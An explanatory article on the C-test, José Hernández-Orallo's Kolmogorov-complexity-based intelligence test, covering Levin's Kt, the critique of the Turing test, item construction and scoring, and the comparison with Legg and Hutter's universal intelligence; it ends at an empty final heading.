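# Hernández-Orallo's C-test, an intelligence test based on Kolmogorov complexity

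## What is the C-test, and why was it proposed in place of the Turing test?

The C-test is an intelligence test in which a subject sees the start of a letter sequence and has to say what comes next. The C stands for comprehension. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, introduced it in 1998 with Neus Minaya-Collado. In 2000 he proposed it as a better practical test of intelligence than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. In October 2026 he published a new version for AI systems that uses language models instead of the original's small abstract computer.

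C-test items look like the letter series in ordinary IQ tests, which can have more than one reasonable answer. For example, the series a, b, b, c, c continues with c if the first letter appears once, the second twice and the third three times, but with d if every letter after a appears twice. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives this series as one that the C-test rejects, because the programs for the two rules are about equally long. In an IQ test, the test designer decides which answer counts. The designer also cannot say how hard an item is until a sample of people has tried it, and the resulting figure describes the item only relative to those people.

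In the C-test, the correct continuation of a letter sequence is whatever the shortest program that prints the visible letters would print next. That program's length and running time together determine the item's difficulty. The sequence a, b, c, a is an acceptable easy item because every short program that prints those four letters prints b next.

### Programs, complexity and search

The theory dates from the 1960s and 1970s and rests on Turing machines, the simple abstract computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. A universal Turing machine can run the program of any other, so it can serve as a fixed reference for measuring program length. Ray Solomonoff used one to address the problem of induction, or how to predict the rest of a sequence from its first part. If a universal machine receives random bits, the chance that the first ten spell out a particular 10-bit program is 2^-10, or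 one in 1,024. For a 20-bit program, it is about one in a million. Solomonoff's method takes every program whose output begins with the terms seen so far, weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length, and adds up the weights of the programs that produce each possible next term. Short programs contribute most to these sums, which makes the method a numerical form of Occam's razor.

*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) describes the test's letter sequences as being in the spirit of Solomonoff's problem. The test simplifies Solomonoff's procedure by using only the shortest explanation to determine the answer, rather than a weighted sum of explanations.

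The length of that shortest program is the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence, after Andrei Kolmogorov. For a reference machine U and a string x,

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

The string "ab" repeated a thousand times has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop can print it. For a thousand letters drawn at random, there is almost certainly no program that prints them and is much shorter than one that lists them all.

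No algorithm can compute K for every string. Showing that a 40-bit program is the shortest one that prints x requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no procedure can decide in every case whether a program will stop. The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K, so finding shorter programs can only lower the estimate.

K also depends on the choice of reference machine. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff was the first to state, limits that dependence. For any two universal machines, the values of K for the same string differ by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. This is because one machine can run any program written for the other if an interpreter is placed in front of it, which adds only the interpreter's length. A constant of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a string with a K of a million bits, but the 2014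 note gives C-test series with difficulties of 9, 12 and 14, and an interpreter can easily be longer than that. Hernández-Orallo himself says the theorem gives some stability only where K is not very small. For sequences as short as these, it does not guarantee that two reference machines will even rank the items in the same order.

For the difficulty of an item the C-test uses a relative of K that Leonid Levin introduced in 1973. Levin's Kt adds the running time of the program:

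Kt(x) = min { length of p + log2(steps that p runs) : U(p) = x }.

A 10-bit program that runs for 64 steps has a total of 10 + log₂ 64 = 16. If a 12-bit program prints the same string in 8 steps, its total is 12 + log₂ 8 = 15, so the string's Kt is 15, although its K is still 10. Unlike K, Kt is computable. Once someone has found a program with a total of 16, only finitely many combinations of program and running time have a lower total, and a computer can try them all. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* that the invariance theorem also holds for Kt, provided the machines can simulate each other in linear time. A slowdown by a constant factor adds only a constant to the logarithm of the running time, whereas a quadratic slowdown would double it.

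Levin's universal search explains why these two quantities are added. It is a procedure for finding a program when one can only run candidates and check their output. In round k, the search runs every program of length n, up to n = k, for 2^(k-n) steps, so shorter programs get more time. The 10-bit program in the example gets the 64 steps it needs in round 16. If no program is the beginning of another, round k takes at most 2^k steps in all. Round 16 therefore takes at most 2^16 = 65,536 steps, and all the earlier rounds together take fewer than that. The search thus finds the program in less than twice 2^16 steps. The base-2 logarithm of 2^16 is 16, which is the program's length, 10, plus the logarithm of its running time, 6.

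Each additional bit of Kt doubles the search, so an item five bits harder than another needs 32 times the work. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) uses the same reasoning to explain why aaaaaaa seems easier than aacaeag. A solver who searches through possible patterns reaches the rule for aaaaaaa much sooner.

Someone who knows the alphabet and has seen such puzzles before tries likely patterns first rather than searching blindly, so Kt is better read as an upper bound on the effort than as a prediction of it. Only trials with people could show whether Kt still ranks items by how hard people find them.

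### The case against the Turing test

Turing's imitation game, introduced in a 1950 paper, has a judge and two hidden players. In the original version, a computer and a woman both present themselves as a woman over a teletype. In the version now standard, a human judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and has to say which is which. Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, recalls that Turing wrote the paper to counter nine arguments against intelligent machines, and that the name "test" became established only later.

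*Beyond the Turing Test* appeared in 2000 in a journal issue on Turing and artificial intelligence. Hernández-Orallo objected that the Turing test depends on humans both as the standard a machine must match and as the judges who decide whether it has. He wanted a measure that gives a degree instead of a pass or a fail, separates several abilities, and does not use humans as the reference. It should also treat intelligence as a kind of information processing, and examiners should know what they are measuring. He later explained that the title meant both that researchers should leave the Turing test behind and that machine intelligence might go well beyond human abilities and deviate from them.

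Experience with real Turing tests supports much of the complaint. Legg and Hutter observe that a machine has to hide its speed at arithmetic and fake typing errors to pass, and that the result depends on who the judges are. Judges have mistaken clearly unintelligent programs for people, and at least one human failed because, a judge said, no human being would know that much about Shakespeare. Since subjects can fail for knowing too much, the test is a poor guide to anything above the human level.

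*Alan Turing and Artificial Intelligence* (Akman and Blackburn, 2000), the introduction to the journal issue, opens with a remark by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett took Turing's point to be that "there might be inhuman ways of being intelligent", and that nobody should be species-chauvinistic about the insides of an intelligent being. On that reading, Turing still required an intelligent being to behave like a human, though not to work like one inside. Hernández-Orallo proposed dropping the requirement of humanlike behaviour as well.

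*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) derives both tests from a single scheme in which a judge evaluates a subject's responses. The scheme yields the Turing test when human judges try to tell people from machines, and the C-test when the judge accepts only the continuation produced by the unique minimal program.

The C-test is claimed to apply equally to humans and non-humans because it doesn't use human answers to set the key or human failure rates to set the difficulty. The claim has limits, because a subject still has to perceive letters and understand that it is being asked to continue a sequence, and because people chose the alphabet and the reference machine.

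### Dowe and Hájek's compression requirement

Others wanted to repair the Turing test. The best-known objection to it is John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook and produces perfect Chinese replies. Ned Block made the related argument that a machine could in principle pass by looking up its answers in an enormous table. Dowe and Hajek (1997) responded in *A computational extension to the Turing Test* by proposing that a machine should also have a compressed representation of the subject matter, which a table of ready answers is not. They called the 1998 version "non-behavioural" because an examiner has to inspect more than the conversation to find out a program's size.

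How much the requirement adds depends on whether a table could pass the test without it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that no table could, because a Chinese speaker can answer infinitely many different sums, so any finite rulebook that passes must contain an algorithm for arithmetic. The argument holds if the judge has unlimited time. But there are only finitely many questions a judge could type in an hour, and a finite table could cover them all, though nobody could build it. Dowe and Hájek's requirement excludes that table as well.

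Hernández-Orallo came to use compression independently and at almost the same time, but in a different role. In the C-test, compression determines each item's correct answer and difficulty, while the examiner scores only the letters the subject gives. As Legg and Hutter note, the look-up objection applies to any test that considers only outward behaviour, including this one. A system could earn full marks by looking up its answers in a table of every item up to some difficulty. Fresh items make such a table harder to prepare, but it remains logically possible.

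The 2000 paper nevertheless questioned whether to combine the two kinds of test. In the retrospective, Hernández-Orallo gives as a reason that one can add almost anything to an open-ended conversation, from bodies and senses to compression questions, but most additions bring new problems without solving the old ones. A human judge still compares the machine with a human, and the outcome still varies with the judge. If the compression questions measure inductive ability on their own, the conversation mainly adds a check on how human the subject seems. In *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and a colleague value the 1997 proposal for much the same reason: it made inductive ability something one could formalise and perhaps test separately.

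### What conversation can reach

Defenders of the Turing test can answer that a test made of letter series leaves out most of what people mean by intelligence. A judge in the Turing test can ask about a joke, a recipe or a quarrel between neighbours, follow up an evasive reply, and teach the other party something new. These exchanges draw on language, knowledge of the world and interaction, none of which a subject needs to continue a series of letters. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues partly agree. They credit the Turing test with covering broad sets of tasks, and they judge the C-test too narrow to be a general test because it measured a single ability. Hernández-Orallo's remedy was to add tests of other abilities.

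French, in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), makes a stronger claim for conversation. He argues that a judge can use "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations below the level of deliberate thought, to probe the network of concepts a person builds over a lifetime. He concludes that no computer could pass a rigorous test without having experienced the world as humans do, and that the right questions would reveal even physical differences between the candidates. Language models have since learned from an immense written record of human experience, which weakens the premise that a machine must have that experience itself. And if a typed conversation can reveal that a candidate has a different body, the test can fail an intelligent being for that difference, which was Hernández-Orallo's objection to it.

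Stevan Harnad defended Turing's criterion in the same journal, in *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001). He aims for a model of the mind that matches the original in everything it can do, and he ranks tests in a hierarchy that starts with partial, "toy" ones. Letter series would rank near the bottom. That ranking is fair if the aim is to reproduce a human mind, but it matters less for comparing very different minds on one scale, which doesn't require total likeness to a human.

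### The argument revisited in 2020

Twenty years later, Hernández-Orallo found that AI researchers hardly mentioned the Turing test any more. Tests based on algorithmic information theory, the field that K and Kt belong to, had influenced how people thought about intelligence, but very few evaluators used them. He thought the Turing test survived in debates about AI partly because people had not agreed on a working alternative.

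He also criticized ordinary AI benchmarks for measuring machines against humans, which stopped working once machines did better. People had labelled the pictures in the image-recognition benchmark CIFAR-10, so it was unclear what it would mean for a machine to recognize them better than people. In Pac-Man, an AI system reached the maximum of 999,990 points, almost four times the best human score of 266,330. He called this ratio meaningless because the game's designers had chosen the points arbitrarily. When machines beat a benchmark, researchers usually wrote a harder one, which again required people who could think up the problems and check the answers.

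He proposed replacing the human judges with machines. He took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces imitations, such as pictures, while another learns to tell them from the real thing. In what he called Turing testing, a machine judge learns to distinguish an imitator from the real entity and adapts its questions as it goes. In adversarial testing, the subject does not have to imitate anyone, and a machine tester looks for the problems that reveal most about the subject's ability. Those are typically problems that the subject has about an even chance of solving, since the tester learns little from very easy or very hard ones. To find them, the tester needs a scale of difficulty that is not based on human performance. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado had wanted Kt to provide such a scale in 1998.

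## How are the items built, graded and scored, and how did people do?

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado needed a specific reference machine to turn Kt into a test, and they chose a very small one. Hernández-Orallo likens it to a RISC computer, a processor with a few simple instructions, and says that its language is Turing-complete, meaning it can compute whatever a universal Turing machine can. Programs in this language print letters one after another. The examiner goes through the possible programs systematically, runs them and compares what they print. The difficulty of a series, h, is the lowest value of program length plus the logarithm of running time among the programs that print it.

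A much simpler machine, invented for this report, illustrates the procedure, though it is not universal. It holds one letter at a time, beginning with a, and has four instructions. W prints the current letter, N moves to the next letter, P moves to the previous one, and J jumps back to the start of the program. The alphabet forms a circle, so N turns z into a. Choosing one of four instructions takes two bits.

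The program W N N N J prints a, moves on three letters and starts again, which produces a, d, g, j, m and so on. Its five instructions take up 10 bits. It prints the fourth letter on its 16th step, which adds log₂ 16 = 4, for a total of 14. None of the 340 programs with one to four instructions prints a, d, g, j, which an examiner can check by running them all. Of the 1,024 programs with five instructions, only W N N N J does. On the 1998 machine the same series has a difficulty of 9, so a difficulty figure means little unless you know which machine it comes from.

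For each difficulty level, Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado drew several series at random, with equal probability (Hernández-Orallo, 2015, *C-tests revisited*). The designer's taste therefore affects which items appear only through the design of the language and the rules for admitting a series.

### Rules, listings and exceptions

The 1998 paper is titled *A formal definition of intelligence based on an intensional variant of algorithmic complexity*. In logic, an extensional definition of a set lists its members, as in 2, 4, 6, 8, and an intensional definition gives a rule, as in "the even numbers between 1 and 9". Kolmogorov complexity makes no such distinction, because the shortest program for a string may contain a rule, a list of the string's letters, or a mixture.

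Suppose someone writes "ab" a thousand times and gets one letter wrong. The shortest program would probably repeat "ab" and then correct the mistake. Specifying which of the 2,000 letters to change takes about 11 bits, far fewer than listing the whole string. This program compresses the string very well, but the rule "repeat ab" doesn't account for the wrong letter.

In the C-test, comprehending a series means finding a rule that accounts for it with no exceptions and no noise. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, call such a rule a "projectible" pattern.

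Exceptions are a problem in a prediction test because they can justify any answer. "The odd numbers, except that the sixth is 12" fits 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 as well as "the odd numbers" does. A description that just lists the terms has the same problem, since it can end in anything. As a series gets longer, a list grows by about 4.7 bits per letter if all 26 letters are equally likely. An exception grows only logarithmically, because it needs more bits to point to a position in a longer series, and a complete rule stays the same length.

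The ban on exceptions makes the answers cleaner, but the test then misses a good part of what people call understanding. To find the pattern in noisy measurements, someone has to decide which irregularities to ignore, and test-takers never have to do that on the C-test.

### Items with only one defensible answer

Even without exceptions, two complete rules can fit the same letters. The C-test therefore uses only "unquestionable" items, meaning that no program of similar complexity fits the shown letters but continues them differently. The series a, b, c, a qualifies, but a, b, b, c, c does not, because it fits both "the nth letter n times" and "one a, then every letter twice". Showing a sixth letter would remove the conflict. If that letter is c, only the first rule still fits, and the seventh letter is d.

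On the toy machine, we can measure how much longer a program must be to continue a series differently. Printing a, d, g, j and then anything other than m takes at least 14 instructions, or 28 bits, a comfortable margin over the 10 bits needed to continue with m. For a, b, c, a, the shortest program is W N W N W P P J, which has eight instructions and continues with b. But a nine-instruction program can spell out the four letters and print another a. The margin is only two bits, so the examiner's decision would depend on what counts as a similar length. Showing one more letter, a, b, c, a, b, raises the margin to six bits.

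An examiner who used the toy machine could also accept the series a, b, b, c, c, which Hernández-Orallo rejects. On that machine, the four-instruction program W N W J prints those letters and then d, while the shortest rival program needs eight instructions. The rule "the nth letter n times" requires a counter, which the machine lacks. The choice of machine thus affects which series have a correct answer, as well as how difficult they are. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledge that the restrictions on items reduced the problems of rival patterns and of the choice of machine but did not completely solve either.

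A wide enough margin keeps the answer correct when the universal machine changes. If switching machines changes the length of any program by at most c bits, the best program can get c bits longer and its rival c bits shorter. An answer whose program is more than 2c bits shorter than its rival is therefore correct on both machines. The item's difficulty can still shift by up to c bits.

Unquestionability also limits how hard a short series can be. A listing of the letters can continue with any letter and be equally complex, so a series whose simplest description is a listing has no unique continuation. Hernández-Orallo proves in the 2026 paper that the shortest program for an unquestionable item must be simpler than the listing by at least the margin that the test demands. A harder rule is more complex, so the examiner has to show more letters before the rule is simpler than the listing by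 that margin.

### Three published series

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe print three series from the C-test:

| Difficulty (h) | Letters shown | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The first item moves forward three letters at a time. The second interleaves two series. The letters in the odd positions are a, z, y, x, which run backwards from a around the circular alphabet. Those in the even positions are a, c, e, which skip one letter each time. The missing eighth letter is in an even position, so it is g. A solver has to notice that there are two series and keep track of both.

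The third series was published with its answer but not its rule. One rule that fits all ten letters splits them into three blocks: "c, a, b", "d, b, c, c" and the unfinished "e, c, d". The first letters of the blocks are c, d, e and the second letters are a, b, c. The rest of each block is the letter that comes after its second letter in the alphabet, written once in the first block, twice in the second and three times in the third. The third block needs two more d's, so the next letter is d.

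A solver can also get the mark with less work by noticing that, from the seventh letter on, each letter is one step later in the alphabet than the letter four places before it. The seventh letter is c, so this shortcut also gives d for the eleventh. But it doesn't explain the first six letters, so it amounts to a partial listing. The two approaches disagree only at the twelfth letter, where the blocks give d and the shortcut gives f. An examiner who asks for one letter can't tell which approach a solver used. Asking for several would distinguish the two and make a lucky guess less likely.

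### From hit ratios to a score

The examiner first works out the hit ratio at each difficulty, the share of its items that the subject answers correctly. The score is then

I = Σ h^e × HitRatio(h), summed from h = 1 to the highest difficulty in the test, H.

The exponent e sets how much extra credit harder items earn. If e = 0, all levels have the same weight, so a subject with hit ratios of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 at difficulties 1, 2 and 3 scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. If e = 1, each ratio is multiplied by its difficulty, and the same subject scores 1 + 2(0.5) + 3(0.25) = 2.75.

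The choice of e can change who comes out ahead. If one subject has hit ratios of 1, 0.5 and 0, and another has 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the first wins by 1.5 to 1.4 when e = 0, but the second wins by 2.7 to 2 when e = 1. In the 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo says that whether failing easy tasks matters more than excelling at difficult ones depends on what the evaluator is interested in.

Hernández-Orallo prefers hard items to count at least as much as easy ones. With equal weights, a subject who solves everything up to difficulty 20 scores twice as much as one who stops at 10. With e = 1, which weights each item by its difficulty, the totals are 210 and 55, almost a fourfold difference.

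Large weights also reward luck. Someone who picks one of 26 letters at random has a hit ratio of about 0.04 at every level. On a test that runs from difficulty 1 to 14, this guesser would score about 0.5 with e = 0 and about 4 with e = 1. A person who solved every item of difficulty 1 and 2 and left the rest blank would score 2 with e = 0 and 3 with e = 1, so with e = 1 the guesser would score higher. An examiner can correct for guessing or ask for more than one letter. A single total does not reveal guessing, but a plot of the hit ratio against difficulty, which Hernández-Orallo calls an agent response curve, would show it as a low, flat line.

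The examiner can also use such a plot to find the interval where the hit ratio falls from near 1 to near 0, and put most of the items there.

### The trial with people

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado gave the same people the C-test and a conventional IQ test. The C-test series were laid out much as they would be in an ordinary IQ test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report a high correlation between the two sets of results. In 2015, Hernández-Orallo adds that people's performance correlated with the difficulty of each exercise, and he calls the results preliminary. These later accounts don't give the number of people tested or the size of either correlation.

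The missing numbers matter because a correlation is less precise when fewer people are tested. If the correlation were 0.7 with 30 people, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.45 to 0.85, so the relationship could be anything from moderate to very close. With 300 people, the interval would run from about 0.64 to 0.75.

It is also unclear how hard people found the items. The 2015 paper plots their hit ratios for difficulties from 7 to 14. The three published series fall in the same range, so the trial and the examples seem to share one scale. Yet the text, like that of the 2014 note, says that the hit ratio seems to be very small "from difficulty 8 on". Taken literally, this would mean that hardly anyone could continue a, d, g, j, which has a difficulty of 9. That is very hard to believe. "Difficulty 8" may instead refer to the eighth level in the plot, which is difficulty 14, where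 a very low hit ratio is plausible, but neither paper says this.

The trial suggests that, over a narrow range of Kt, people tended to do worse on series with higher values. This is still useful because Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado computed the difficulties without looking at human answers. A program's length and running time on a tiny abstract computer might have been unrelated to how well people did.

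Kt may not be the reason. The harder published series are also longer, with four, seven and ten letters, and they require a solver to keep track of more things at once. A cruder measure, such as the number of letters shown or the number of interleaved strands, might have predicted the hit ratios about as well. One could test this by comparing items of the same length but different Kt, to see whether Kt still predicts which ones people fail.

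The correlation with IQ is not very surprising, because letter series have been a standard part of intelligence tests since at least the 1930s, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone used them, and people who do well on one set of letter puzzles usually do well on another. The result shows that series computed from programs still work as test questions, but series that a psychologist wrote by hand would probably have correlated with IQ too. IQ tests are validated on humans, so the correlation is not evidence of what the score means for a machine.

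### The cost of grading

Computing Kt exactly is slow because each extra symbol in a program multiplies the number of candidate programs by the number of instructions in the language. With seven instructions, for example, there are 7^15, or about 4.7 trillion, programs of 15 symbols.

Only the examiner has to run the search, and only once, before anyone takes the test. The examiner can then give the same graded item to many subjects, as long as it stays secret.

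How well this reply holds depends on the item's difficulty. If h counts bits, Levin's search reaches difficulty 14 in fewer than 2 × 2^14 = 32,768 steps, which a computer can do almost instantly. The 4.7 trillion programs in the example correspond to a difficulty of around 42, since 2^42 is about 4.4 trillion, and that is still feasible for an examiner who needs only a few items. At difficulty 60, the search would take more than 10^18 steps, or over 36 years at a billion steps a second. To ensure that an item is unquestionable, the examiner also has to search beyond the program of lowest complexity for alternatives, and each extra bit of margin doubles the work.

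The examiner can save some of this effort by writing a program first and using its output as the series. The program's complexity is then an upper bound on the item's difficulty. The hard part is ruling out a program of lower complexity that produces the same series, or a rival program that gives a different answer. If the examiner skips this check, the item may be easier than its rated difficulty, or have a second answer that should also be marked correct.

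Enumerating candidate programs was feasible for series that people can solve, but Hernández-Orallo now calls it intractable for items meant to be too hard for much stronger solvers. In C-test ONE, he replaced it with a search in which a language model generates the candidate programs.

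## Is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence a generalisation of the C-test?

Every C-test item is a row of letters that stays the same whatever the subject answers. In most items the subject supplies the next letter, and in some a letter missing from the middle, as in a, x, _, v, w, t, u, where the answer is y. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter proposed a measure for agents whose actions can affect what happens next. This measure is usually seen as extending the C-test from predicting sequences to acting in environments. Hernández-Orallo shared that view in 2010 but rejected it in 2014.

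### The formula and AIXI

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(-K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

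E contains every environment that a computer can simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit of description halves the environment's weight. An agent with an expected total reward of 0.5 in an environment with a K of 10 adds 0.5 × 2^-10, or about 0.0005, to its score.

One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each round. Climbing earns nothing, but in the next round the agent slides down and earns 16 times the reward for resting in that round. An agent that considers only the next reward never climbs, while one that looks two rewards ahead does. Comparisons like this suggest that Υ ranks more flexible agents higher. Legg and Hutter put the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learning program, because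 Deep Blue could only play chess, which is a single environment with a low weight.

The formula comes from Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, a theoretical agent. AIXI weights every environment by how simple it is and how well it fits the agent's experience so far, then takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. Hutter had defined an ordering of agents with AIXI at the top, and Legg and Hutter derived Υ from that ordering, so AIXI has the highest possible Υ. No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable.

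### Resemblance and influence

Legg and Hutter say the C-test is related to their measure, since Solomonoff's theory and Kolmogorov complexity inspired both. They write that universal intelligence "could be viewed as generalising the C-Test from passive to ...", because AIXI extends Solomonoff's method from predicting sequences to acting.

Universal intelligence can be called a generalisation of the C-test in the sense that the two are similar, but Legg and Hutter say their formula came from AIXI. They discuss the C-test in a survey of other people's proposals, and they rely on it as evidence that a practical test is feasible. It was the only formal definition of intelligence they knew of that had produced a usable test, and it showed that a test could replace Kolmogorov complexity, K, with the computable Kt.

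Hernández-Orallo and Dowe go somewhat further, calling the C-test a "static precursor" and saying that Legg and Hutter followed the earlier steps, under the strong influence of AIXI. The idea of an interactive version does predate Legg and Hutter's measure. The 1998 paper mentions agents with input and output devices in a complex environment, and the 2000 paper suggests giving exercises one at a time, possibly with rewards and penalties. But Legg and Hutter had their own route to the idea through AIXI.

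Legg and Hutter mainly criticise the C-test for being static. Succeeding in the real world, they argue, requires being "more than an insightful spectator". Someone continuing a series has to find a rule, but never has to explore, plan or give up a small reward for a larger one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept this and add that interaction demands more of perception, attention and memory. They also point out that universal intelligence is a definition without a test, whereas people have taken the C-test.

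Universal intelligence generalises the C-test in the range of tasks it covers. Legg showed in his doctoral thesis that sequence prediction is a special case of interaction with an environment. An environment can show the terms of a series, treat the agent's action as a guess and reward a correct one. The later dispute is about how to combine the results.

### Which environments count most

The C-test averages a subject's results within each difficulty and then adds up the averages, usually with harder levels counting at least as much as easier ones. Universal intelligence is a single weighted sum over environments. Hernández-Orallo showed in 2014 how to rewrite such a sum in the C-test's form by grouping the environments by K and giving each group the total weight of its environments. But the weights sum to at most 1, so the groups' weights must shrink towards zero as K increases.

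Suppose level h has a combined weight of 2^-h. Agent A earns full reward at levels 1 to 4 and none at higher levels. Agent B fails level 1 but earns full reward at levels 2 to 14. Agent A scores 0.94 and agent B about 0.5. If all levels counted equally, as they can in the C-test, A would score 4 and B would score 13.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the weight. Many of these could be useless for a test, such as one that always gives the same reward. The share depends on how the machine encodes programs. If programs are written in four-bit characters, with one of the 16 possible characters reserved to mark the end, each extra character allows 15 times as many programs but divides the weight of each by 16, so the combined weight of all programs of a given length falls by only a sixteenth per character. An encoding can make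 this decline arbitrarily slow but cannot prevent it.

Legg and Hutter argue that the measure must give simple environments more weight if it is to reward agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations. Any single environment can punish sound reasoning. In their example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying "Yes" wins each of the first twelve notes, so an intelligent player says "Yes" to the 13th without hesitation, unaware that the questioner will shoot anyone who does. A less intelligent player who says "No" survives by luck.

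Υ thus measures how well an agent would do on average in environments chosen at random, with simpler ones more likely to be chosen. The C-test's total measures how well a subject copes as difficulty rises. An evaluator could reasonably want either measure. But universal intelligence is not a generalisation of the C-test in this respect, because replacing letter series with environments does not turn the C-test's total into Υ.

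### Hard tasks and complex tasks

Hernández-Orallo's deeper objection is about what makes a task difficult. In a letter series, the shortest program that prints the letters is both the task and its solution. But the policy that succeeds in an environment is separate from the program that runs it, and can be far simpler or far more complex.

Legg and Hutter had noticed this too. They describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even doing nothing is optimal. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add an environment whose complex part can be reached only through one particular sequence of actions. If the sequence is 20 choices between two actions, an agent choosing at random has about one chance in a million of ever reaching that part.

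An acceptable policy need not be much more complex than its environment, because it could include a copy of the environment's program and use it to work out which actions bring reward.

Legg and Hutter kept environmental complexity as the basis for their weights, since an agent applying Occam's razor compares explanations of its world, not solutions to a task. Hernández-Orallo chose the solution instead. He defines the difficulty of an environment as the length of the shortest acceptable policy:

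h(μ) = min { length of π : expected reward of π in μ ≥ 1 − ε }.

The tolerance ε is how far below the maximum reward of 1 an acceptable policy can score. Suppose an environment has a 500-bit program because it draws elaborate pictures, but it gives most of its reward for pressing two buttons alternately. A 5-bit policy that always presses the left button scores 0.5. A 9-bit policy that alternates scores 0.95, and a 60-bit policy that also handles rare exceptions scores 1. With ε = 0.1, the difficulty is 9. In universal intelligence, the same environment would have a negligible weight of 2^-500.

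With ε = 0.01, the difficulty would be 60. Hernández-Orallo considers the choice of the threshold ε unimportant because, for any environment, one can construct another with rescaled rewards. His argument holds for the set of all environments, but an examiner who uses a particular environment still has to choose ε, and that choice can change the environment's difficulty rank.

On this definition, no policy can succeed at a task whose difficulty exceeds the policy's length. If an 80-bit policy succeeds at a task, then the task has an acceptable policy of 80 bits, so its difficulty is at most 80. The policy's hit ratio is therefore zero at every level above 80. An examiner can give all levels equal weight and the total will still be finite.

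For real agents, this ceiling is usually too high to matter. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters is a policy of up to 16 billion bits, and no examiner could test that many levels. Hernández-Orallo suggests stopping at a difficulty of about 200, because searching through policies that long without prior knowledge would already be extremely hard.

The ceiling also disappears once running time counts towards difficulty, as it does in the C-test. If an 80-bit policy takes 2^100 steps to succeed at a task, its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its steps is 80 + 100 = 180. The task's difficulty can then be as high as 180, and could be higher if the policy took even longer to succeed. Hernández-Orallo acknowledged this again in 2015. One remedy is to limit the number of steps. With a limit of 2^20, the 80-bit policy cannot succeed above difficulty 100. Otherwise the examiner has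 to restrict the range of difficulties or let the weights decline after all.

The C-test draws the series within each level with equal probability. This is impossible when a level contains infinitely many environments, as it can, because infinitely many environments can share the same shortest acceptable policy. Hernández-Orallo therefore uses 2^-K again, but only within each level, so simple environments are still drawn most often there but no longer determine how much the level counts.

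### Why the reference machine matters so much

Universal intelligence weights each environment by 2^(−K), so adding a constant to K multiplies the weight by a constant factor. If two reference machines give values of K that differ by 10 bits, the weights differ by a factor of 1,024. The invariance theorem limits the difference in K to a constant, but most of the weight belongs to environments with a small K, where that constant can be large relative to K.

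One can exploit this by building a reference machine that favours a chosen environment. Given any universal machine, one can define a new one on which the one-bit program 0 runs that environment. Every other program must begin with ten 1s, and the new machine runs the rest of it as the original would. The new machine is still universal. The chosen environment has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have at most 2^-10, or about 0.001. An agent that earns full reward in the chosen environment and fails everywhere else gets at least 99.8% of the maximum score.

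Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved a general result of this kind in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Any computable policy can have a universal intelligence arbitrarily close to the maximum if the universal machine is chosen to suit it. An AIXI built for one machine can also score close to the minimum on another. Their construction gives most of the weight to environments that punish an agent forever once it departs from a chosen policy.

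Hernández-Orallo had made a similar point in 2014, when he called the use of 2^-K a "metadefinition" because it can yield virtually any performance measure, depending on the machine. Legg and Hutter had also warned that changing the machine could reorder agents, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. The 2015 proof does not rule out this expectation, because it uses deliberately contrived machines. It does mean that a ranking cannot be justified just by the machine's being universal. The choice of a particular machine also has to be defended, and Legg and Hutter said that nobody had found an elegant way to single one out.

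### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tried to turn universal intelligence into a test that an examiner could stop at any time. They required environments in which the agent's actions can, at every point, still affect its rewards. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent acting at random should average 0, so a positive score indicates better-than-random performance. They also replaced K with program length plus the logarithm of the environment's longest response time.

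The test begins at complexity 1 and gives the agent one microsecond in the first environment. After each environment, the algorithm multiplies the complexity level by 1 plus half the average reward. For example, at level 8, an average reward of 0.5 raises the level to 10, and −0.5 lowers it to 6. The time allowed grows by half each round, and no environment appears twice. The final score is the average reward over all the environments used.

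The tiny starting time lets the same procedure test both very fast and very slow agents. The time allowed reaches about one second after 34 rounds, which take two seconds in all, but those rounds count towards the average. In a test lasting about four minutes, a person would have less than a second per environment in 34 of about 46 rounds, and would probably score close to zero in most of them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intended speed to count for more in a short test, but they allow a longer starting time when something is known about the agent. An examiner who wants to separate speed from intelligence would need to use one.

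### The anYnt trials

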